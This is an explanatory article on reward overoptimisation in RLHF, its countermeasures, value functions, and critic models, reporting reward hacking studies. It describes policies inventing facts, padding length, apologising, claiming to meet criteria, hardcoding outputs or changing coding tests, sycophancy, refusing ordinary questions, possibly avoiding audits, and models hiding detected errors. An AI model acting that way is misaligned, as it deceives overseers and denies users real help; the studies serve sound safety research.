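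Developers who collect ten times as many comparisons can therefore optimise further, increasing the KL divergence by about 2.3, the natural log of 10. In best-of-N sampling, where the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, they can draw ten times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain was close to linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A line in M fitted much worse (0.571), but a line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so these results alone can't establish the square root. The larger proxies did favour it when the labels had no noise. The team hasn't yet tested the formula with human preferences or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

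### A plateau instead of a fall

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found no rise and fall under best-of-N with up to 256 samples, so they ran that test with reinforcement learning instead. The best-of-N result doesn't contradict Gao's curve, because in the worked example above the gold reward peaks at 147 samples and is only 0.4% lower at 256.

The paper treats overoptimisation as rent-seeking, the economic term for earning money from a regulator's rules without producing anything of value. The "rent" is proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support. Wang's team used policies and proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The gold reward was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. For reinforcement learning, the team paired Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama proxies, and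 gave the Qwen proxy less training data so that both proxies were 79.8% accurate.

After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one Qwen run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The gold reward mostly levelled off, and its largest fall from the peak was about 0.1 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which Gao's team left out of most of their runs. The gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations with a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 with two stronger penalties.

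More labels also reduced the problem in best-of-N sampling. With 64 samples, the unsupported share of the gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000. Whether the proxy and policy came from the same model family mattered much less. Proxies scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but policies from that family were no better at exploiting them.

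### The shortcuts reward models learn

A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang's team asked their policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy invented details in 83% of its answers and the Llama policy in 95%. After training with the Qwen proxy, these rates rose to 97% and 100%. After training with the Llama proxy, they fell to 17% and 30%, but the policies also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions. The Qwen policy left 67% unanswered and the Llama policy 98%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

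Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy to answers that looked careful. The two had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, so measuring accuracy did not reveal that they would push policies in opposite directions.

Duan and colleagues trace such shortcuts to two causes: inconsistent human labels, and the tendency of neural networks to rely on easy features that predict the labels. Length is the best-known example. In Wang's experiments, the Qwen policy's average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens when it trained with the Llama proxy. Across the four pairings, length accounted for an estimated 14% to 30% of the unsupported gain, though this estimate is based on a correlation and overlaps with the effect of formatting. To measure that effect, the team removed features such as headings and bullet points and rescored the same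 words. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when the policy and proxy were both Qwen, but at most 4% with the Llama proxy.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed. *OPD Before RL* (2026) similarly describes policies that could get high scores from a judge by claiming to have met its criteria. A critic can also earn reward by reporting bugs that don't exist.

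Whether a shortcut spreads depends on whether it earns extra reward. Wang's proxies gave about the same score whether or not an answer adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, and this kind of sycophancy didn't increase. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a reward model trained on different preference data, and PPO roughly doubled the rate at which a Llama model abandoned correct answers when users disagreed.

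### KL penalties and ensembles

Beigi and colleagues compared several countermeasures on three shortcuts: sycophancy, excessive length, and gaming coding tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or changing the tests. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows their own method, which uses a separate classifier called the Auditor.

| Measure | Before RL | PPO alone | KL penalty | Ensemble | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
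|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
| Test gaming (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 40.6 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Passes unseen tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty reduced all three shortcuts, but it also reduced some of the real improvement because it doesn't take quality into account. In Gao's experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao's team warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

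A developer also has to choose the right penalty, or the right time to stop. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model, Pythia 1B, to summarise posts. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, and with 0.001 it collapsed. A developer without a gold reward would see only the proxy reward rising.

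Ensembles of reward models had mixed results. Ono and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions, and replacing the single reward model with an ensemble of three raised its win rate against reference answers from 26.9% to 38.3%. For Pythia's summaries, an ensemble lowered the win rate from 21.0% to 6.1%, below the 15.7% Pythia had before reinforcement learning. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar, but using larger members didn't help Pythia.

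Wang's team rewarded each answer with the lower of the scores from two proxy reward models. Judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when training used one proxy. Its answers had grown to 728 tokens. Both proxies had learned from the same labels, so they could share mistakes. With a direct penalty on length, answers shrank to 152 tokens and the win rate fell to 60.4%.

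### Refreshing the reward model

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much developers gain by updating the reward model with new labels during training. If the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. In the reinforcement learning example above, four stages would add about 1.5 to the peak of 1.11. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. It can't hold for every k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases.

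Retraining a whole reward model repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues update only a small part of it after each step of policy training, and give the reward model the policy's internal states as an extra input. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, compared with 28.4% with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

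The method uses no new human labels. In each group of answers, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the reward model overrates apologies, an apology is likely to be the preferred answer, and the update can strengthen the mistake. The accuracy test doesn't rule this out, because its pairs come from an existing dataset rather than from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

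### Distrusting fragile advantages

Ono and colleagues change how much the policy learns from each score, without changing the reward model. If a reward model's error flips the sign of an answer's advantage, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily such a flip could happen.

If the weights in the reward model's output layer move by a distance ε, answer j's advantage can change by at most ε times the distance between that answer's internal state h and the group's average. The method therefore multiplies each advantage A by

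$$1 - \frac{\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar{h}\rVert}{|A_j|}$$

For example, if ε is 0.1 and the distance from the average is 2, the advantage could change by 0.2. A decrease of that size would only shrink an advantage of 0.5 to 0.3, but it would turn an advantage of 0.1 into −0.1, and the policy would learn to avoid the answer instead of repeating it.

This raised the win rate of Pythia's summaries from 21.0% to 60.0%, with almost no extra computing time. It also kept the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers around 60%, instead of letting it fall towards 50%, the level of guessing. The benefit was smaller or absent for stronger models. On the same task, the win rate rose from 89.9% to 91.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and fell from 66.9% to 66.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

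SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 whether or not SignCert-PO was used. It also addresses only errors in an advantage's sign, not in its size. Ono's team chose each method's settings by win rate under the gold reward, which developers don't have in ordinary training.

### Auditing during training

Beigi's team train two models against each other to detect exploits of a fixed reward model. The Hacker, a policy, learns to get high scores from the reward model without being detected. The Auditor, a small classifier, learns to use the reward model's internal state to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. The team then train an ordinary policy, multiplying each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine.

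In a test with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 and 0.89, so they hardly distinguished the two groups. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. Multiplying the reward by the square of these estimates leaves a genuine answer with about 79% of its reward and an exploit with about 4%. This method needs positive scores, because shrinking a negative score would raise the reward.

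The Auditor gave the best combination of results in the table above, although test gaming remained well above its starting level of 3.8%. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy also reduced average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, but lowered test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The method needs access to the reward model's internal state. It can miss mistakes that come from the preference labels, because the Auditor uses those labels to learn what counts as genuine.

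During training, Wang's team audited a random share of answers and replaced each one's proxy reward with its gold reward. If the proxy had overrated an answer by more than a set tolerance, they also subtracted a penalty equal to the excess multiplied by a factor F. They set F to 1 divided by the audit probability, so it fell as audits became more frequent. They tested this only with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy.

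| Share of answers audited | F | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All answers given the gold reward | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, partly because a rare but huge fine lets a few answers dominate an update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, compared with −7.5 with 20%. Fines also seem to help beyond the effect of the extra gold scores, since auditing 5% of answers without fines gave a win rate of only 68.0%. In ordinary training, each audit would need a careful human check or a more trusted model, so the 20% version would cost ten times as much as the 2% version.

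The team also tried auditing only the answers on which two proxies disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, but as the policy changed, the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. They found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than they expected, compared with 0.1% under random audits. That could mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

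## The value function: the critic inside reinforcement learning

PPO needs an advantage for every token, but a reward model gives only one score per answer. Dividing the credit among the tokens is known as the credit assignment problem, and reinforcement learning researchers usually solve it with a value function. Its older name, the critic, comes from "actor-critic" methods, in which the policy (the actor) chooses actions and the value function (the critic) evaluates them.

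### The reward and the target at each token

PPO treats each token as an action with its own reward. The KL penalty divides neatly among the tokens, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The reward for token t in an answer of T tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

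where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before t. Every token pays its own share of the penalty, and only the last one also receives the reward model's score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set β to 0.05. At that setting, a token that training has made twice as likely costs 0.035 points.

The value function's prediction before token t is V(s_t), where s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and a target, which in the simplest version is the sum of the rewards from token t onwards. If two answers begin with the same tokens and later score 1.5 and 0.5, the prediction with the lowest squared error for their shared beginning is 1.0. The right prediction also depends on how the policy tends to continue the answer, so the value function has to keep learning as the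 policy changes.

### Generalised advantage estimation

The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the change in the prediction when the policy writes it, plus any reward that arrives at once:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

After the last token there is no more reward to come, so V(s_{T+1}) is zero. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which taught simulated robots to run, each advantage also includes later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

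$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The full formula has a second factor, γ, which makes distant rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets it to 1.

Suppose a three-token answer gets a final score of 1.5, the value function's predictions before each token are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, and there is no KL penalty.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
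|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Prediction after it, or the final score | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With λ = 0, each token gets credit only for the immediate change. With λ = 1, it gets the final score minus the prediction before it, so it also gets credit for everything that came later, which makes the estimate noisy. If the policy had picked a worse third token and the answer had scored 0.5, the first token's advantage would fall from 1.1 to 0.1 with λ = 1 but stay at 0.3 with λ = 0.

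A low λ has the opposite weakness, because it relies on accurate predictions. Suppose the correct prediction before token 3 was 0.7, so token 2 made no improvement. With λ = 0, token 2 still gets an advantage of 0.4, and the mistake recurs in every answer with that beginning. With λ = 1, the faulty prediction doesn't affect token 2's advantage. It still affects token 3's, but it shifts the advantage of every token the policy might have chosen there by the same amount, so it favours none of them on average. Schulman's team consider bias worse than noise, because more samples average out noise, but bias can lead training to a poor policy however many samples it uses. A common compromise is λ = 0.95.

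None of these settings corrects the reward model, so better credit assignment can also help a policy find the reward model's mistakes faster.

### Starting from the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network. In an earlier design, the value function shared a network with the policy, and value updates could damage the policy's language ability early in training. Using separate networks led to higher reward but took more memory. It also let the team initialize the value function as a copy of the reward model, which already takes the same text as input and outputs a number on the right scale.

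Starting the value function as a copy of the reward model became the usual choice. Ouyang and colleagues rejected 175-billion-parameter reward models partly because their unstable training made them poor starting points for value functions. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, also used such a copy, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), a software library for RLHF, describes the copy as "a stable starting point".

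The objection is that a reward model learns to score complete answers, while a value function has to judge incomplete ones. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training uses only the last one. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues printed these numbers for one summary. They began at −4.87, stayed negative for nearly the whole text, and reached 0.24 just before the end marker and 0.65 at the marker. In every answer they examined, almost all the numbers before the end marker were negative.

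A value function that starts with these outputs skews the advantage of nearly every token. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the summary's second token gets an advantage of 0.65 − (−4.87), or about 5.5, and the end marker gets 0.41. Early tokens get high advantages merely because they are early. Many versions of PPO, including this team's, then subtract the batch's average advantage, which can make the advantages of late tokens negative.

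The value function can recover from this bad start. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, raised the same objection, then tested it on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model. Initializing the value function from the reward model or from the fine-tuned language model led to similar results. Training the value function before the policy made learning more stable, and they recommended it.

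### Value pretraining

Long reasoning made the problem much worse. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, using a program that scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers −1. Under ordinary PPO, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward did not depend on length, so the researchers examined the advantages and found that they were higher for earlier tokens.

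Their first fix was value pretraining. They froze the policy, sampled answers from it, and trained the value function on the actual rewards before letting the policy learn. The error fell quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, as the value function learned which tokens were promising. The slow phase mattered too. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% with 100. It was only 25.1% with 150, perhaps because the value function overfitted.

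The second repair changed λ, which affects both the value function's targets and the advantages. With λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of only 0.006. The value function's early predictions are then trained almost entirely on its later predictions, which may themselves be wrong. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 1 for the value function's targets and kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The value function can still learn from noisy targets because it learns their average, but noisy advantages slow the policy's learning. With pretraining and λ = 1 for the targets, accuracy was 41.3% when the policy used 0.95, 41.9% when it used 0.99, and 29.4% when it also used 1.

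These scores are from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Ordinary PPO scored 5.6% under the same limit. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, is larger partly because the 49.0% run had twice the limit.

Much of the same ByteDance team then added further changes in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). One change adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the answer, giving 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The team also removed the changes one at a time. These are some of the results on the 2024 AIME, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

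| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| DeepSeek's model trained with GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method without a value function | 50 |

Value pretraining made the largest difference, although removing one part from a finished system doesn't measure what that part would achieve alone. The value function also doesn't account for all of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, since about six points of VAPO's score come from extra imitation of correct answers. Both ByteDance papers used rewards from programs that check answers, so they are only indirect evidence about value functions that predict a learned reward model's scores.

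Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, tested a more radical version on preference data. They argue that if no new labels arrive during training, a value function can learn directly from the existing labels everything it could learn through a reward model. They therefore train one value model in advance, freeze it, and use its predictions as advantages. The model's input includes samples of the policy's other answers, so that it can adjust to different policies. The method matched or beat established ones on three tests of chat answers, while using 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time.

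The method's weak point is that it freezes the model. The team's proof that the two routes are equivalent assumes that both produce accurate values for the policy being trained. As the policy changes, a frozen model may stop meeting that condition, whereas PPO's value function can keep adapting. The policy also optimises directly against the frozen predictions, so it can exploit any errors in them.

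### What GRPO gains and loses

PPO for language models normally keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the value function, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy. GRPO removes the value function, which avoids the need to pretrain it and the risk that its predictions are bad.

GRPO instead uses the group's average reward, which estimates the value of the prompt alone. If the group in the three-token example averages 0.4, GRPO gives every token an advantage of 1.1, before dividing by the standard deviation. A value function with λ = 1 gives 1.1, 0.8 and 0.4. GRPO's advantages therefore don't reflect that the answer was already going well before its last token. If a solution contains a false step but still reaches the right result, GRPO reinforces the false step as strongly as the rest. This partly averages out over many samples, because useless steps also appear in answers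 that fail, but learning the difference takes more samples.

A poor value function is much worse than none. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with the shorter limit, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO, which has no value function, scored 35.8%, and PPO with the two repairs scored 41.9%. With the longer limit, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Using a value function also doesn't necessarily reduce sampling. *VAPO* still drew 16 answers per prompt, and it scored five points lower without the repeated sampling.

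Research published in 2026 uses both approaches. For example, Beigi and colleagues trained with PPO, while *OR Else* describes GRPO. GRPO is the safer choice when a developer lacks the resources to train and check a good value function. CTRL, a method for training language-model critics, avoids value networks because its developers found them noisy.

### Steering a frozen model

A value function can also guide a policy without changing it. In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022), Kim, Lee and colleagues introduced CriticControl, which left GPT-2 frozen and trained only a value function. GPT-2 completed prompts, a reward model scored the finished texts for a quality such as positive sentiment, and the value function learned to predict those scores from partial texts. The reward models were classifiers rather than models trained on human comparisons.

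When GPT-2 then writes, CriticControl multiplies the probability of each likely next token by

$$\frac{V(\text{text with the token})}{V(\text{text so far})}$$

Suppose the text so far has a 0.4 chance of ending up positive, and GPT-2 assigns a probability of 40% to "wonderful" and 60% to "dull". If "wonderful" would raise the chance to 0.7 and "dull" would lower it to 0.2, dividing each by 0.4 gives multipliers of 1.75 and 0.5. The new probabilities are 70% and 30%. They add up to 100% here because the value function's prediction of 0.4 equals the average of 0.7 and 0.2, weighted by GPT-2's original probabilities. To save computation, CriticControl adjusts only the ten most likely tokens at each step.

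CriticControl reduced the measured probability of toxic text from 52% to 8%, and disturbed GPT-2's fluency less than rival methods did. On film reviews, it raised the share of positive continuations from 57% to 90%, according to a sentiment classifier. But the reward came from the same kind of classifier, fine-tuned on the same collection of reviews. When people compared the texts, they found CriticControl's more positive 41% of the time and ordinary GPT-2's 36% of the time, and rated the rest equal.

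## Critics trained on human-written critiques

A language-model critic, unlike a value function, describes an answer's flaws in words. The simplest way to train one is to teach it to imitate critiques written by people.

### What makes a critique good

A good critique is true, important, and checkable by a person. For example, the earlier function should refuse to open files outside "/safedir". The critique "The check also accepts /safedir_old/keys.txt" meets all three conditions. "abspath() leaves '..' in the path" is false. "The variable name 'full' is vague" is true but trivial. "This code is insecure" is true and important but gives the reader nothing to test.

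*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) includes the third condition in its definition of a valid critique. It defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, meaning evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid if a given verifier upholds it within a fixed budget, so the same critique can be valid for an expert with an hour but not for a beginner with five minutes.

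Whether a critique finds the important errors needs to be measured separately. On a rating scale in *The Critique of Critique* (2024), a critique of a wrong answer gets 5 if it confirms that the answer is wrong but misses the important errors. It gets 7 if it clearly identifies those errors and suggests how to fix them.

The conditions can also conflict. McAleese and colleagues give the example of one critique that describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and another that makes two minor complaints. It isn't obvious which is better, so they had labellers rate completeness, invented bugs, nitpicks and overall quality separately.

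### Six tasks for one model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI published the first full study of such critics, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise what a passage says about one topic and to criticise the summaries. Labellers wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They then wrote about 15,000 critiques, mostly of model-written summaries, for the training set.

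One model learned six tasks together. The passage in the example below is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft.

| Task | What the model is given | Example of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | A question and an answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | A question and an answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
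| Helpfulness | A question, an answer and a critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Refinement | A question, an answer and a critique | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |
| Direct refinement | A question and an answer, without a critique | A better answer |

Saunders and colleagues used one model to write both answers and critiques, so that the critic would have whatever knowledge the answer-writer had. They trained it only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. This limits what the critic can learn, because it gets no reward for finding a flaw that people missed. They point out that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written.

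People found the best model's critiques helpful more often than those of a prompted InstructGPT-style model, but much less often than critiques written by humans. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. Labellers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest model's answers and fewer than 70% of the strongest model's.

### Helping people find flaws

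To test whether the critiques were useful, Saunders's team asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. For half of the tasks, labellers also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, people doing their best, and people who had planted a subtle flaw.

Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labellers also found more major and critical ones. They might have accepted false critiques because they saw so many. The misleading summaries with planted flaws provide a way to check this, because the person who wrote each one knew what was wrong with it and could judge the other critiques too.

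| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that their writers judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is fairly solid, at about 2.5 times its standard error. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but there were more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

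*AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary by a former colleague of the team, calls the test with planted flaws the cleanest evaluation in the study. But people could read and evaluate these summaries in about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how much critics help when the work is too hard for people to evaluate alone.

The team had first tried using critiques to help people compare answers, the task developers use to collect preference labels. Critiques written by humans made those comparisons significantly more accurate. The model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

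### Choosing critiques with a learned score

Although the critic learned by imitation, the researchers also used a learned score to select its critiques. For the helpfulness task, they took the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" and calculated

$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the critique scores 0.75. The score comes from about 42,000 human judgements of whether a critique was valid and helpful, rather than from comparisons, but it can be used in the same way as a reward model's score. The team used it to sort the critiques that labellers saw and to pick the best of N critiques before asking the model for a refinement.

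Refinements based on a critique beat direct refinements only when the critique was selected by its helpfulness score. Larger N seemed to improve the results, though they were noisy. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of refinement.

The advantage is less clear when both methods use the same amount of computation. Choosing the best of eight critiques and then refining was about as good as writing eight new answers and choosing the best. Writing eight direct refinements and choosing the best may have been better than either. The selected critiques raised the win rate against the original answers to only about 60%, which is suggestive but not decisive evidence that the critiques were good, according to the commentary.

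The score also has the weaknesses of other learned scores. One summary contained the word "principals" instead of "principles", and all five of the model's critiques were about that word, so best-of-N could return only a spelling correction. The score was correctly higher for "'principals' should be 'principles'" than for a suggestion to add an "l", but two versions of the correct critique that differed only in a final full stop scored 0.70 and 0.73. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their score favoured nitpicks over severe flaws. Its labels recorded whether a critique was helpful but not how severe the flaw was.

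They also tested the score on pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The model wrote N critiques of each summary, and they treated the summary whose top-scoring critique had the higher score as the worse one. This method identified the honest summary more reliably as N grew, but never as reliably as the model's direct prediction of whether a summary was flawed.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

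That result suggests that a model can detect flaws that its critiques don't explain. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and flawed answers (D), and critiquing an answer (C). A gap is the difference in performance between two of these abilities. A positive CD gap, for example, means that the model discriminates better than it critiques.

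To put the abilities on one scale, the team had the model write two answers to each question and compared three ways of picking one:

- **G:** Pick at random.
- **D:** Pick the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- **C:** Have the model criticise both answers and a person rate the critiques, then pick the answer with the less serious valid critique.

They then measured how often each pick beat a random one, counting a tie as half a win. Random picking scores 50%. A perfect picker chooses the same answer as a random picker half the time, which is a tie, and a better one the other half, so it scores 75%. If D scores 62% and C scores 57%, the GD gap is 12 points, the GC gap is 7 and the CD gap is 5.

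The experiments covered summaries and four synthetic tasks for which a program could check both answers and critiques. The generation-discrimination (GD) and generation-critique (GC) gaps were positive unless the model couldn't do the task at all, so both discrimination and critiques helped to choose better answers. The critique-discrimination (CD) gap depended on the task.

| Task | What a critique has to identify | CD gap |
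|---|---|---|
| Summarising a topic | Any flaw | Positive, and about the same for all model sizes |
| 3-SAT: making every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that is false | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetising a list | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE: answering questions about a text | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

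C has an advantage over D because a person or program checks each critique. A model can guess that a digit is wrong, and the checker can reject the guess if it is mistaken. A negative gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model explains more than it can detect. The positive gap for summaries is more striking because critiques did worse even with this advantage. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one improved C, but C still seemed to fall short of D.

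### Why a model may detect a flaw without explaining it

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) interprets the gap as evidence that models know about problems they "can't or don't articulate". This matters most if a model could try to mislead its supervisors, but there are more ordinary explanations for the gap.

Discrimination can rely on statistical clues, so a model may predict that an answer has a flaw without identifying it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might, for example, recognise the style of a labeller whose answers often have flaws. People can similarly tell a cat from a dog in a photo without being able to explain how.

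A model may also be better at detecting that an answer is flawed than at critiquing it because a critique has to commit to a particular flaw. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 8% chance of being wrong. There is a 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, chance that at least one is wrong, so a discriminator should predict a flaw. But a critique of any one claim has only an 8% chance of being right. The critique is less reliable in this case because the model can't identify which claim is wrong, not because it is withholding information.

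The CD gap also doesn't reliably measure all of a model's knowledge. In later code experiments by McAleese and colleagues, critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs in cases where a trained discriminator was most confidently wrong.

### Why labellers may misjudge critiques

Using critiques to help people only makes sense if critiques are easier to evaluate than answers. Saunders's labellers agreed on about 75% of comparisons between critiques, which was no higher than their agreement on answers. A reward model trained on such comparisons would therefore learn from labels about as noisy as ordinary preference labels. Some of the disagreement may be about which of two real flaws matters more, so 75% agreement doesn't mean a quarter of the judgements were wrong.

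Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that everyone makes. A labeller who hasn't read the passage carefully may find a confident but false critique convincing. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Planted flaws were their only objective test of a summary's quality.

Labellers agree more when they are asked more specific questions about critiques. McAleese and colleagues found that their labellers often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better overall. They agreed more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it, and they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug.

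### What later work has found

*Shepherd* (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter critic on only 8,000 examples, and people rated its feedback about as highly as ChatGPT's. *HelpSteer3* (2025) collected written feedback and edited answers from more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions, and used this data to train one model to give feedback and another to revise answers using that feedback.

Research has found that the gap between generating and discriminating depends on what a model has learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models 150 invented facts. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones as correct. A model that produces the right answer may therefore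 still be unreliable at judging answers.

Models also don't reliably improve their answers by criticising them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models often turned correct solutions into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of feedback. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder for other models to detect, much as labellers had found fewer flaws in the outputs of Saunders's stronger models.

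Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that models detect errors they don't mention. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, they inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into models' reasoning on school maths problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models reached the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases although their written reasoning ended in the wrong result. They openly corrected the mistake in less than 6%. But silent correction was rare for the models' own errors. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered from only about one in nine of its own faulty chains of reasoning.

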